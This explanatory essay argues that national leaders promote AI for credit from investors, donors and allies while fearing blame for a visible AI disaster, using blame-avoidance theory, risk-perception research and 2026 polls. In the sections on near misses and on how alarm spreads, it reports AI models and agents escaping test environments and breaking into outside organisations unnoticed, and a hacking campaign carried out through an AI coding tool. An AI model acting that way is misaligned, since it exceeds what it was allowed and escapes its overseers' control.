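# Why national leaders promote AI and fear a visible AI disaster

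## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people used to think needed human judgement, such as writing, programming or finding weak points in other software. National leaders gain politically if voters credit them with its benefits, such as new investment or a lead over rival countries. But they or their party could lose office if AI causes a disaster that the public notices and blames on them. Political scientists call the resulting motives credit claiming and blame avoidance, and were studying both long before AI became a political issue.

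### Credit and blame

*Credit claiming* means acting so that voters believe a politician caused something good. The idea comes from Mayhew's study of the United States Congress. *Congress* (1974) sorts what members do to win re-election into three activities: advertising, or getting their name known; position taking, or saying things their voters like to hear; and credit claiming, or making people believe that the member personally got the government to do something those people wanted. A voter who thinks a politician can make good things happen has a reason to keep that politician in office.

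This only works if people believe the claim. Mayhew thought a member of Congress could take credit for a dam in the home district, perhaps even without having had anything to do with it. Hardly anyone would believe a member who claimed to have curbed inflation, because Congress has 535 members and voters have no easy way of finding out who did what. Mayhew remarked in passing that if there were only one member, this difficulty would disappear, and that member would get the credit or blame for whatever the government as a whole did. A president or prime minister is much closer to that case, so can plausibly claim credit for a boom in AI investment but will find it hard to disown what goes wrong.

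It is uncertain how many votes leaders gain from getting credit. *Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025), a working paper on American legislators, found that people believe legislators' claims of credit and respond well to them, but that few people ever hear one. National governments get more coverage than legislators, but *Why don't citizens give governments credit when they deliver* concludes that they also struggle to get recognition, partly because they depend on the media to report their claims.

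*Blame avoidance* means acting so that voters do not hold the politician responsible for something bad. Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that this is the stronger of the two motives. Voters have a "negativity bias": they react more strongly to losses, real or possible, than to gains of the same size. If one town gains 500 jobs and another loses 500, the government should expect more anger from the second than gratitude from the first. Unlike politicians who simply want good policy or applause, those who know this keep awkward issues off the agenda, find scapegoats, pass decisions to someone else, or drop an unpopular position and join the popular side.

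Voters may be less punishing than Weaver supposed. Wenzelburger (2014), in *Blame avoidance, electoral punishment and the perceptions of risk*, reported findings that voters do not systematically punish governments for cutting welfare benefits, even though such cuts are among the plainest losses a government can impose. Voters may forgive these losses, or governments may cut only where they expect to escape punishment, or hide the cuts well. If governments are choosing or hiding their cuts in this way, the findings could partly reflect successful blame avoidance.

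Timing is part of the reason leaders promote a risky technology even if blame weighs more than credit. *From Claiming Credit to Avoiding Blame*, a study of how Congress handled asbestos, models both motives. Politicians can claim credit openly, claim it quietly, begin to avoid blame, or do everything they can to avoid it. Their choice depends on conditions that change over time, including what the public knows about the hazard, which politicians can influence by making information easier or harder to get. The asbestos record is consistent with the model. It covers only one substance and one legislature, but the pattern is useful for thinking about AI, whose benefits are already visible while its worst harms are still mostly forecasts.

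### What counts as a high-profile AI disaster

The event that leaders have most reason to fear is a *high-profile AI disaster*. An event is one if it meets three conditions:

- It does serious harm.
- AI played a part in it, and people know that it did.
- The general public hears about it.

A cyberattack that shut down a country's hospitals would count as a visible AI disaster if it became public that the attackers had used AI. So would a biological attack by people who had used an AI model to plan it.

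Official definitions do not take the public's reaction into account. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out a scale for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. An "AI incident" is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. A "serious" incident involves a death or harm of similar gravity. An "AI disaster" is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. A single death therefore makes an incident serious, but it would not normally be enough for a high-profile AI disaster, where the harm is closer to the top of the scale.

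Voters can react only to disasters they have heard of, though a regulator can sensibly count the others too. The cause also has to be clear. *When have warning shots led to international*, a review of how governments responded to past alarming events, lists unambiguous evidence of cause among the conditions that favour international agreement. In the privacy association IAPP's *AI risks are here*, a speaker on a panel about future AI shocks says that the biggest event does not always produce new regulation, and that timing, public pressure and media reaction also matter.

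Four cases show where the definition draws its line.

**A secret intrusion.** In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used its programming tool, Claude Code, to carry out the hacking. According to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the operators tried to break into about 30 targets, including banks and government agencies, and got into some of them. The public learned of the campaign in November, from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Until then, voters could not have blamed anyone for it. The disclosure made AI's role known and drew some public attention, but the spying left services running, so it did too little harm to count as a visible AI disaster. If the same intruders had switched off a power grid, a leader's exposure to blame would still have depended on someone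 discovering and disclosing AI's role.

Perset and Aranda class **near misses** as "hazards", since they could have led to harm but did not. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had escaped test environments and broken into three outside organisations, none of which had noticed (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). The company found the cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar escape. These were actual intrusions, so the OECD's "hazard" may be too mild a word. Politically, they were still near misses, because ABC News described no serious damage, even though AI's role was beyond doubt and the story got national coverage. Such events can still matter to a leader as a sign that worse is coming.

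**Slow job losses.** Unemployment caused by AI could hurt far more people than a cyberattack, and the OECD's wording allows for harm that builds up gradually. But AI's role in job losses is usually unclear. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, a 2026 conversation, the policy analyst Anton Leicht points out that governments have only patchy data on AI's effect on work, and that some firms already blame AI for layoffs that have little to do with it. Sudden, concentrated losses could make AI's role clearer. Leicht imagines 20,000 people losing their jobs and the news reporting that AI had wiped out the work. That would come close to meeting all three conditions if AI really was the cause. Otherwise it would fall outside the definition, though it might do the leader just as much harm.

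A **stock-market crash** is not a high-profile AI disaster if it happens because investors decide that AI companies are worth half what they paid. Many people would lose savings and the headlines would mention AI, but the cause would be a mistake about prices, not something an AI system did. This holds even if the crash ruins a leader who had taken credit for the boom. A crash set off by faulty AI trading programs would count if it did enough harm and investigators traced it to those programs.

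### Five premises

With these terms in place, the central argument runs as follows.

1. **Leaders gain when voters see them promoting AI.** They can claim credit for investment, jobs and national prestige.
2. **The public fears AI, but the fear has only a loose connection to votes.** A person can dislike AI intensely and still vote on prices or immigration. The weight an issue carries in someone's vote is its *salience*, and it is separate from what that person thinks about the issue.
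3. **Voters can blame a visible disaster on the incumbent.** This requires *retrospective voting*, which means voting for or against incumbents according to how things went while they governed. It also requires *attribution*, a judgement about who was responsible.
4. **Prevention has visible costs and invisible results.** A rule that delays a new AI model annoys its maker at once. Nobody holds a celebration for the attack that did not happen.
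5. **Leaders therefore promote AI loudly, choose cheap and visible protection, and tighten rules only when a disaster seems close.**

The fifth is really a prediction from the other four, and a little arithmetic shows how it follows. Suppose a safety rule is certain to cost a leader some support, *C*. It lowers the chance of a disaster before the next election by *d*. If a disaster happens, voters blame the leader with probability *a*, and the blame costs *L*. On electoral grounds alone, the rule is worth having when

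*d* × *a* × *L* > *C*.

In an invented example, advisers put the chance of a disaster at 2%, the rule would halve it, and the chance of blame is 50%. Then *d* is 0.01 and *a* is 0.5, so the rule is worthwhile to the leader only if the loss from blame is more than 200 times the rule's cost. If a powerful new model leads the advisers to raise their estimate to 20%, and the rule would still halve the risk, the loss only has to be more than 20 times the cost. A leader who had rejected the rule might then adopt it without any change in values. Other protection works mainly by lowering *a*. For example, a *voluntary commitment*, which is a company's promise to a government that no law enforces, may barely affect *d*, but it costs little and gives the leader a visible action to point to after a disaster.

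In *The AI Takeoff Political Economy* (January 2025), Leicht offered a version of this argument as advice. Leicht recalled that the growth of American nuclear power stalled after the accident at Three Mile Island and that the Soviet Union grew wary after Chernobyl, and concluded that anyone who wants political support for AI should care a great deal about preventing disasters. Three months later, in *The political economy of AI*, an interview with Pethokoukis (2025), Leicht said that after major job losses or some AI-driven harm, Democrats could easily blame the administration's light touch and its closeness to the technology industry. Republicans, Leicht argued, would therefore do well to make some effort to prevent harm "on your watch". If the fourth premise is right, leaders will take only part of this advice, because the effort loses them support now and its success would be invisible.

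The same government can have both incentives. In May 2026, the White House was considering a safety review for *frontier models* (the most capable AI models at a given time). Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described economic and technology advisers who worried about slowing deployment and security officials who worried about a major AI-enabled cyberattack. Citizen Digital's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* relayed a New York Times report that officials also wanted to avoid the political fallout from such an attack.

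There is evidence against the fifth premise too. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* compared a decade of news coverage with a hand-built list of regulatory events. AI events rose from 0.15 to 1.00 per month after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, when coverage of AI was unusually positive. Perhaps any kind of attention produces rules, even without alarm. Lawmakers may have been reacting to the technology itself, and counting events doesn't measure how strict each one was, but the finding is still a real difficulty for a theory in which fear drives regulation. Separately, Leicht warns in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that a shock may produce the wrong response, as when France relied on a fortified line that German forces went around in 1940.

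The argument also assumes that leaders care about staying in office, their party's fortunes or their legacy, so it can still apply to a president who may not run again. It assumes that voters notice a disaster and remember it when they vote. It leaves out leaders' fear for their own lives. *Warning shots*, an essay on whether governments will act before a catastrophe, argues that politicians could mostly wait for past disasters to happen before acting because they were not personally in danger, whereas advanced AI threatens them too. A leader who believed this would act early regardless of the polls.

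Sincere belief is harder to separate from electoral calculation, because a leader who thinks AI is good for the country and its dangers are remote would also promote it loudly and regulate it lightly. The best evidence is therefore whether leaders tighten rules when they learn of a new danger or only when voters might hold them responsible for it. These two moments often coincide, so the premises are tested separately in the sections that follow.

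## What leaders gain from being seen to promote AI

Leaders gain several things from being seen to promote AI, but few of them come from voters. Companies can promise billions on the day of a speech and donors can pay within weeks, while better public services take years.

### Investment announcements

On 21 January 2025, the day after returning to office, President Donald Trump appeared with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to announce Stargate, a $500 billion project to build data centres for training and running AI models. Trump said it would create more than 100,000 American jobs. The companies and their backers were to provide the money over four years, but Trump could take credit for the full amount immediately.

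At a White House dinner in September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman thanked Trump for the administration's support of Stargate, according to Fortune (2025). The project's first site, in Texas, was running by then, but *Big Tech Embraces Trump*, a hostile account by the American advocacy group Public Citizen, describes Stargate as held up by disagreements and delays.

Other governments made announcements of the same kind:

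- **Britain.** Keir Starmer's government launched its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025 with a promise to "mainline AI into the veins" of the country. Alongside it came £14 billion of private investment and 13,250 jobs.
- **France.** On the eve of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment and called it France's equivalent of Stargate. France has about a fifth of America's population, so the two sums were similar per head.
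- **India.** When Prime Minister Narendra Modi hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the conglomerates Reliance and Adani promised about $210 billion between them. Adani's share runs to 2035, the year Modi turns 85.

Long schedules suit the leader who makes the announcement, because a successor may have to explain any shortfall. The number of jobs is small for the amount invested. Britain's figures work out at over £1 million of investment per job and Stargate's at about $5 million, since data centres need many builders for a short time and few staff afterwards.

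The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 is the announcement with the best-documented results. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by a Washington research institute, checked all 103 of the plan's recommendations against public evidence up to 27 August 2026. The administration had completed a public output for seven and partly carried out 54. Work continued on nine, and the audit could not verify the other 33. Agencies did best where they could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document. The Department of Energy had identified 16 possible federal sites for data centres and chosen four for a first round, but the audit found no finished data centre and no new electricity supply attributable to the plan. The main reason it gave was how hard it has become to build anything in America.

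Meanwhile, private companies were quickly building data centres. Trump could therefore point to a real boom, and few voters could tell how much of it the government had caused. Mayhew's member of Congress was in a similar position with the dam.

### Growth and share prices

AI investment is now large enough to show up in national growth figures. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the previous quarter. In *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, Rainey (2026) reported that business spending on computers and related equipment rose at a rate of 37.4%. The figures came out on 29 October, five days before the midterm elections. On the way to a rally that day, Trump told reporters that "the country is doing unbelievably well".

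AI's share of the growth is disputed. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimated in November 2026 that AI-related investment had added about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). If that held for the third quarter, AI would account for more than a third of that quarter's growth.

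Such estimates depend on how they treat imports. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports. Suppose a company spends $100 on servers, and $70 of that pays for chips made in Taiwan. Investment rises by $100 and imports rise by $70, so GDP rises by only $30. Rainey noted that a surge in imports of AI-related goods held back growth in the third quarter. An estimate that ignores imports overstates the boom's value to Americans.

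*Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) separated AI's effect on growth through investment, which was already visible, from its effect through productivity, which economists were still debating. Investment pays builders and chip designers now. Higher productivity could eventually raise wages across the economy, but a leader facing an election in two years may be out of office by then.

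Share prices respond faster than most other economic measures, and a president can quote them daily. About six in ten American adults own some shares, but the richest tenth of households own nearly nine-tenths of the total by value. A rising market therefore benefits the wealthy most, and they are also likely to be political donors.

Even uncertain growth is attractive to a government with a stagnant economy. *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?*, a 2026 Irish Times column, gives this as the British government's main reason for hurrying. It reports that the finance minister, Rachel Reeves, hopes AI will spread faster in Britain than anywhere else in the G7 group of rich democracies. This goal is sensible if AI raises productivity, but meeting it would also let Reeves say Britain leads the G7 before anyone knows whether productivity has risen.

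### Standing against rival countries

The White House opened the Action Plan by saying that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Talk of a race helps leaders because it makes promoting AI look like defending the country and makes anyone who wants to slow down seem to be helping China. But The Irish Times column expresses doubt that most people know where the finish line is.

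Foreign governments give leaders much of this reward, and can do so at a single meeting. In June 2026 the United States hosted the second summit of Pax Silica, its initiative with partner countries on AI infrastructure and the supply of chips and minerals. According to the Wilson Center audit, 35 countries signed a statement there on the opportunities of AI. Selling the technology took longer. By late August the American AI Exports Program, meant to help companies sell packages of American AI abroad, had received 78 applications, but the Commerce Department had not publicly named any priority packages.

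Both the host and its guests gained from Modi's summit. India became the first developing country to host the series of global AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. The American delegation came to find customers. Its leader, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, told governments that "real AI sovereignty" meant owning and using the best technology for their own people, and advised them against seeking full self-sufficiency. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) called American AI "the gold standard". A country that followed this advice could claim sovereignty while buying American technology, so both sides would have something to announce.

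Military advantage may be the most important gain, but voters see little of it. The Pentagon gave OpenAI a $200 million contract in 2025, and the president has since directed national-security agencies in a memorandum to get faster access to advanced models. If these measures make the country safer, much of the evidence will be secret, so leaders who want credit for military strength in AI have to talk about it.

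Some gestures do little more than show a leader promoting AI. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence". Franzen (2026) pointed out in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that this changed the government's vocabulary but did not establish that any system had surpassed human intelligence. Still, the order was quick and easy to issue, and it associated Trump with the most ambitious description of the technology.

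### Public services

Of the political rewards for promoting AI, better public services would reach the most voters but take the longest to arrive. Starmer's government promised that AI would speed up planning decisions and help councils find potholes. Drivers may well notice a repaired road, but they have no particular reason to credit AI for it, and even less reason to credit the prime minister.

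The American record again shows that setting up a programme is much easier than improving a service. Federal agencies can now buy commercial AI systems through new central agreements, which the Wilson Center audit lists among the administration's clearest achievements. But government auditors found that four agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their purchases, and there was little evidence that purchasing had improved. A research programme that shares computing power has done better. It has supported more than 600 teams and 6,000 students, including some in every state, though these numbers are small for a country of 340 million.

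China has the most explicit targets. In August 2025 its cabinet issued the "AI Plus" policy, which aims for more than 70% use of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The policy covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections, yet they promote AI at least as hard as leaders who do, so leaders can have strong reasons to promote AI without expecting votes from it. Chinese leaders may still need growth and national prestige to keep the public's consent and their colleagues' support.

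### Donations and access

In the United States, people with a stake in AI also give money directly to political groups. Many of the largest gifts went to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but the law bars federal officials from controlling one. However, *How MAGA Inc. raised so much money* (Crosby and Sims, 2026) reports that Trump has called the fund "my money that I control".

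By February 2026 the group had raised $305 million since the 2024 election. The Brennan Center's *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026) reports that this was five times the previous record for a president's super PAC in the year after an election, and that 96% of it came from donors who gave at least $1 million. The table lists gifts by prominent people and companies in AI. NOTUS, a news site, took its figures from MAGA Inc.'s filing for the first half of 2025. Ellison gave to a nonprofit that did not have to disclose the gift, which became public only in June 2026, in a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Fortune's *Larry Ellison quietly gave $45M to a pro-Trump group* (2026).

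| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Larry Ellison, co-founder of Oracle | Pro-Trump nonprofit | About $45 million | Fortune |
| December 2024 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Trump's inaugural fund | $1 million | Public Citizen |
| January 2025 | Tools for Humanity, a company Altman co-founded | MAGA Inc. | $5 million | Public Citizen |
| First half of 2025 | Marc Andreessen, technology investor | MAGA Inc. | $3 million | NOTUS |
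| First half of 2025 | Advanced Micro Devices, chip maker | MAGA Inc. | $1 million | NOTUS |
| 27 June 2025 | Elon Musk, founder of xAI | MAGA Inc. | $5 million | NOTUS |
| September 2025 | Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc. | $25 million | Brennan Center |

Musk gave far more. Inquisitr's *Trump's super PAC MAGA Inc. spent $471 million in midterms Republicans lost* (2026), relaying other outlets' reporting, put his contributions to Republican causes in the 2026 election cycle at $474 million or more. Musk also owns a rocket company and runs a car maker, so it would be wrong to treat all of this money as a reward for AI policy.

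Donors got time with the president at MAGA Inc. dinners, which cost $1 million a plate. Public Citizen's *MEMO* lists a "Crypto & AI Innovators Dinner" at $1.5 million. The Brockmans and Google co-founder Sergey Brin sat with Trump at another MAGA Inc. dinner on 17 October 2026, in the last weeks of the campaign.

It is harder to show that donors got policy in return. In September 2024 the Biden administration proposed making AI companies report regularly on what they were developing. Raw Story's *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026), drawing on an investigation by The Lever, reports that the Trump administration dropped the proposal less than three months after the Brockmans' gift. OpenAI executives had argued that state AI rules would impede innovation, and in December 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at blocking states from enforcing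 them.

Trump published the Action Plan, which promised fewer regulatory obstacles, two months before the Brockmans gave, so they may have been rewarding a position he already held. Crosby and Sims accept that correlation is not causation, but they also found gifts from crypto, tobacco and medical companies close in time to favourable decisions, so AI donors could be one example of a wider pattern. Whether the gift or the policy came first makes little difference to the first premise, because a leader who expects donations for promoting AI has a reason to keep promoting it.

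The money did little visible good at the polls. MAGA Inc.'s *FEC Form 3X* (2026), a filing with the election regulator, records $471 million of spending in 2026 and $3.5 million left on 23 November. Democrats took both chambers of Congress, with 56 seats in the Senate and, according to Greenwood's *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks of the Midterms* (2026), the largest House majority since 1990. PaidForPolitics' *Who funds MAGA INC.?* calculated that 1% of the group's direct general-election spending in decided races had backed the winner. That figure makes the group's record look worse than it was, since about nine-tenths of the money went to one Senate race in Texas. It also leaves out two affiliated super PACs, through which most of the group's funds went. Republicans might have lost more seats without the money.

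MAGA Inc.'s money is useful for more than winning general elections. Trump cannot run for president again, but he still needs Republicans in Congress to stay loyal. In June 2025 MAGA Inc. bought $800,000 of advertising against Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman who often opposed the president. A large fund makes the threat of such advertising credible even when the money is unspent. Donors can also withdraw support. In autumn 2026 Brockman dropped plans for a second $25 million gift to Leading the Future, an AI-funded election group, according to Stan (2026), *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

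### Whether voters give any credit

So far the rewards have come mostly from investors, donors and foreign governments. Voters may not want what their leaders are promoting. In a 2026 poll of registered American voters, cited in the Irish Times column, 60% said the use of AI was moving too fast and 6% said too slowly.

The usual reply is that voters reward growth even when they dislike its source. Someone who hates data centres may still vote for a government under which their pay has risen. This is called retrospective voting, and it doesn't require voters to know that AI caused the growth.

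The midterms tested this reply fairly directly, and its simplest form failed. Voters gave Trump's party a heavy defeat days after the best growth figure in a year. Mutikani (2026), in *AI-related investment, consumers likely boosted US economic growth in third quarter*, had already noted the contrast between strong growth and households' gloomy view of the economy, along with Trump's record-low approval. An economist quoted there said people were "very upset about high energy and food prices". Voters may care less about GDP than about what they can afford, and spending on servers does little to lower a family's fuel bill. That spending may even have hurt some of them. Rainey reported that home building shrank as data centres squeezed it out.

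One election cannot settle the question. A war with Iran had pushed up fuel prices, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterms. Growth may also have limited Republican losses. If Slok's estimate applies to the third quarter, growth without AI investment would have been nearer 2% than 3.4%. But voters rarely give a government credit for avoiding a slowdown.

There is better evidence that voters reward leaders for particular investments. In survey experiments described in *Incentives to Pander* (2018), the political scientists Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky found that American voters thought better of governors who had offered a company tax breaks to invest in their state, even when the company went elsewhere. But a governor competing for a factory is promoting a specific project in a known place, and most local people want it. A national AI boom is more diffuse, and many people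 who live near proposed data centres oppose them. Claiming credit also helps a leader only if voters hear the claim, and the research on American legislators described earlier found that few do.

The first premise is therefore better supported if it means that leaders gain when investors, donors and allies see them promoting AI. They may also gain votes, but the evidence for that is thin. So in the earlier formula for when a safety rule is politically worthwhile, much of *C*, the support a leader loses by adopting the rule, would come from companies and donors, who notice at once, while much of *L*, the loss from being blamed for a disaster, would come from voters. A president who can't run again but still needs money and loyalty may care more about *C* than the size of the two losses would suggest.

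## What the public fears from AI and asks of governments

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and large majorities want their government to make it safer. A survey experiment in seven countries found a similar preference for safety, though it was weaker in China and India. So most voters probably would not punish a leader for a new safety rule, although companies and donors might. Public fears of AI follow patterns that psychologists first found in the 1970s, when they studied nuclear power and other hazards.

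### How people judge the risk of a technology

A risk analyst may measure a hazard by multiplying the chance of harm by the amount of harm. By that measure, a hazard that kills one person every day is as bad as one that kills 365 people on a single day each year. Most people do not treat the two as equal, and psychologists wanted to know what else people considered.

In an early study, described in *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently*, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics:

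- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- how soon the harm appears
- how well the people exposed to the risk understand it
- how well scientists understand it
- how much control people have over it
- how new it is
- whether it kills people one at a time or many at once
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it
- how severe the consequences are

Many of these ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces a group of related ratings with a single underlying score. *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic's review of the results, describes two main factors. The first is dread. A *dread risk* is one that people feel is uncontrollable, catastrophic and imposed on them without their consent. The second is unfamiliarity, which Slovic called "unknown risk". It is high for hazards that are new, unobservable, poorly understood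 by scientists or slow to cause harm. A third factor, the number of people exposed, appeared repeatedly.

Dread was most closely tied to what people wanted from government. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more they wanted strict regulation. Experts' risk judgements mostly followed the expected number of deaths. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 hazards, while experts ranked it 20th. Slovic argued that ignorance did not fully explain the difference, because people can reasonably care about consent and the chance of a catastrophe as well as the average death toll.

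Unfamiliarity helps explain why a small accident can alarm people more than a large one. The public learns little about trains from a crash that kills many people. But if a kind of reactor has been running for only five years, one minor leak may be most of the evidence people have about its safety, and they may reasonably take it as a warning of worse to come. Slovic called this warning the accident's signal value.

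Later research supports the two factors, with one complication. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) found that catastrophic impact, fatal consequences and feelings of dread still grouped together. But for half of the risks it studied, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate factor. People may therefore feel they have no control over a technology such as AI without yet expecting it to kill anyone.

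### How alarm spreads

Slovic's ratings show how people see a hazard at one moment. In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues tried to explain how an event that does little physical harm can have large social and economic effects.

The process starts with an event or a report of one. News of it passes through what the paper calls "amplification stations", such as scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaign groups and friends. Each station can strengthen or weaken the signal before passing it on. The paper proposes seven steps:

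1. People filter the information and take in only part of it.
2. They work out what that part means.
3. They draw conclusions from it, often with mental shortcuts.
4. They attach values to it and consider what those in charge should do.
5. They check their interpretation against the views of people around them.
6. They decide whether to tolerate the risk or to act against it, or against whoever manages it.
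7. They act, alone or in groups.

Those actions have further effects, including lost sales, political pressure, new regulation and distrust of related technologies. Other people react to these effects, which spreads the consequences further. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, French producers were at first pleased to see a rival in trouble. Then worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25%, regardless of who had made it. One company's AI disaster could similarly hurt companies that have done nothing wrong.

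Amplification is more likely when there is a lot of coverage, when experts disagree, and when the information is presented dramatically or with powerful symbols. Balanced reporting may not help much, because reassuring statements do not necessarily cancel out frightening ones. Kasperson and colleagues also list events with a high signal value. A leak at a waste storage site may lead people to conclude that its managers are not in control, or an official's resignation on grounds of conscience that the managers are hiding something.

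Both kinds of event had close parallels in AI in 2026, though none involved a death or a lasting power cut. The AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that escaped from OpenAI's test in July broke into another company, Hugging Face, and neither company knew at first. In September a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reported that 69% of Americans had followed the news that major AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown.

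The evidence for the theory is reasonable but not conclusive. *Social amplification of risk*, a study of 128 hazard events, found that social processes had a large influence on the size of the economic and social effects. Amplification also varied systematically with the hazard's characteristics, so journalists cannot create equal alarm about anything they choose. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the risk it described grew in the retelling.

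But the theory also allows for attenuation, when people react less strongly than the harm would justify. The 1988 paper gives smoking and driving without a seat belt as examples. Because it allows for both outcomes, the theory is easier to apply after an event than before one. Kasperson and colleagues called it a "fledgling" framework and left open whether it would ever predict public reactions.

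### Where AI hazards fall

Studies of how people see AI have mostly measured perceived risks and benefits rather than dread and unfamiliarity. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports a survey of the German public. Brauner, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that respondents tended to see AI as risky and of limited benefit. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found that academic AI experts saw less risk than the public did and gave that risk less weight. The gap resembles the earlier one between experts and the public over nuclear power.

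Growing use of AI does not seem to have made people more comfortable with it. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* found that Americans' views did not improve between 2024 and 2025, even as more of them used AI. Their strongest concern was unintended consequences. Everyday use may not ease that concern, because someone can use a chatbot daily without learning what a more powerful system might do.

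The three AI hazards that governments discuss most would probably fall in different places on Slovic's two factors:

- **Engineered pathogens** would score very high on dread, because a pandemic can kill huge numbers of people who never agreed to the risk. They would also score fairly high on unfamiliarity. An infection is invisible and its symptoms are delayed, although most adults now remember a pandemic. Kasperson and colleagues used a genetic-engineering laboratory as one of their examples of a place where a small accident could cause great concern.
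- **AI-enabled cyberattacks** would start much lower on dread. People are used to news of stolen passwords and data, which rarely kill anyone. An attack that shut down hospitals or the water supply would score much higher, so the public's reaction would probably depend more on what stopped working than on how clever the attack was.
- **AI agents acting without permission** would score highest on unfamiliarity, because the behaviour is new and the companies concerned may not notice it. Their place on dread is less certain. People plainly worry about losing control of AI, but the 2026 study of risk perception suggests that this worry can be separate from the expectation of mass death.

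Polls give some idea of how these fears compare. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), from an American campaign group, found that 63% of adults believed AI could be used dangerously within a few years. But the question's examples included both developing biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and blackmailing users, so the result doesn't show how many people fear a pathogen in particular. In a September 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% said they were concerned that future AI could threaten humanity's existence. But a dean at the university said Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

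The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants were more concerned about immediate problems, such as job losses and discrimination, than about AI threatening humanity, according to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative. Dramatic warnings did not change this. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones. Even if a leader prevented every AI-enabled attack, the public would therefore still worry about jobs.

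### What Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026

Several national polls took place within three weeks of one another in September and October 2026. Lange reported the first, by Reuters and Ipsos. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported another, by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Reuters and Ipsos then polled again, this time reporting registered voters' answers, which International Business Times described in *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). The table gives one or two central questions from each of these polls and from Quinnipiac's poll.

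| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September; 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | Good 55%, bad 13% | Lange |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Same poll | Is it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, or to stay ahead of the rest of the world? | Safely 73%, ahead 23% | Lange |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September; 1,202 adults | Should safety come before innovation? | Yes 81% | Claims Journal |
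| AP-NORC | 24–28 September; 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slowly 8% | Ortutay and Sanders |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 30 September–5 October; registered voters | Does the Trump administration take AI's risks seriously enough? | Not seriously enough or not at all 57% | International Business Times |

The last poll began the day after Trump announced that AI companies had agreed to police themselves, with outside assessments of their models. Most voters still thought the administration was not taking the risks seriously enough, and 54% thought the same of Congress, though some may not have heard about the agreement yet. A Taiwanese report on the same poll, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), adds that a third of Republicans shared this view of the administration, and that 62% of voters feared AI could escape control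 and endanger humanity's future. More voters saw a threat to American workers in AI (84%) than in foreign competition (74%) or illegal immigration (60%).

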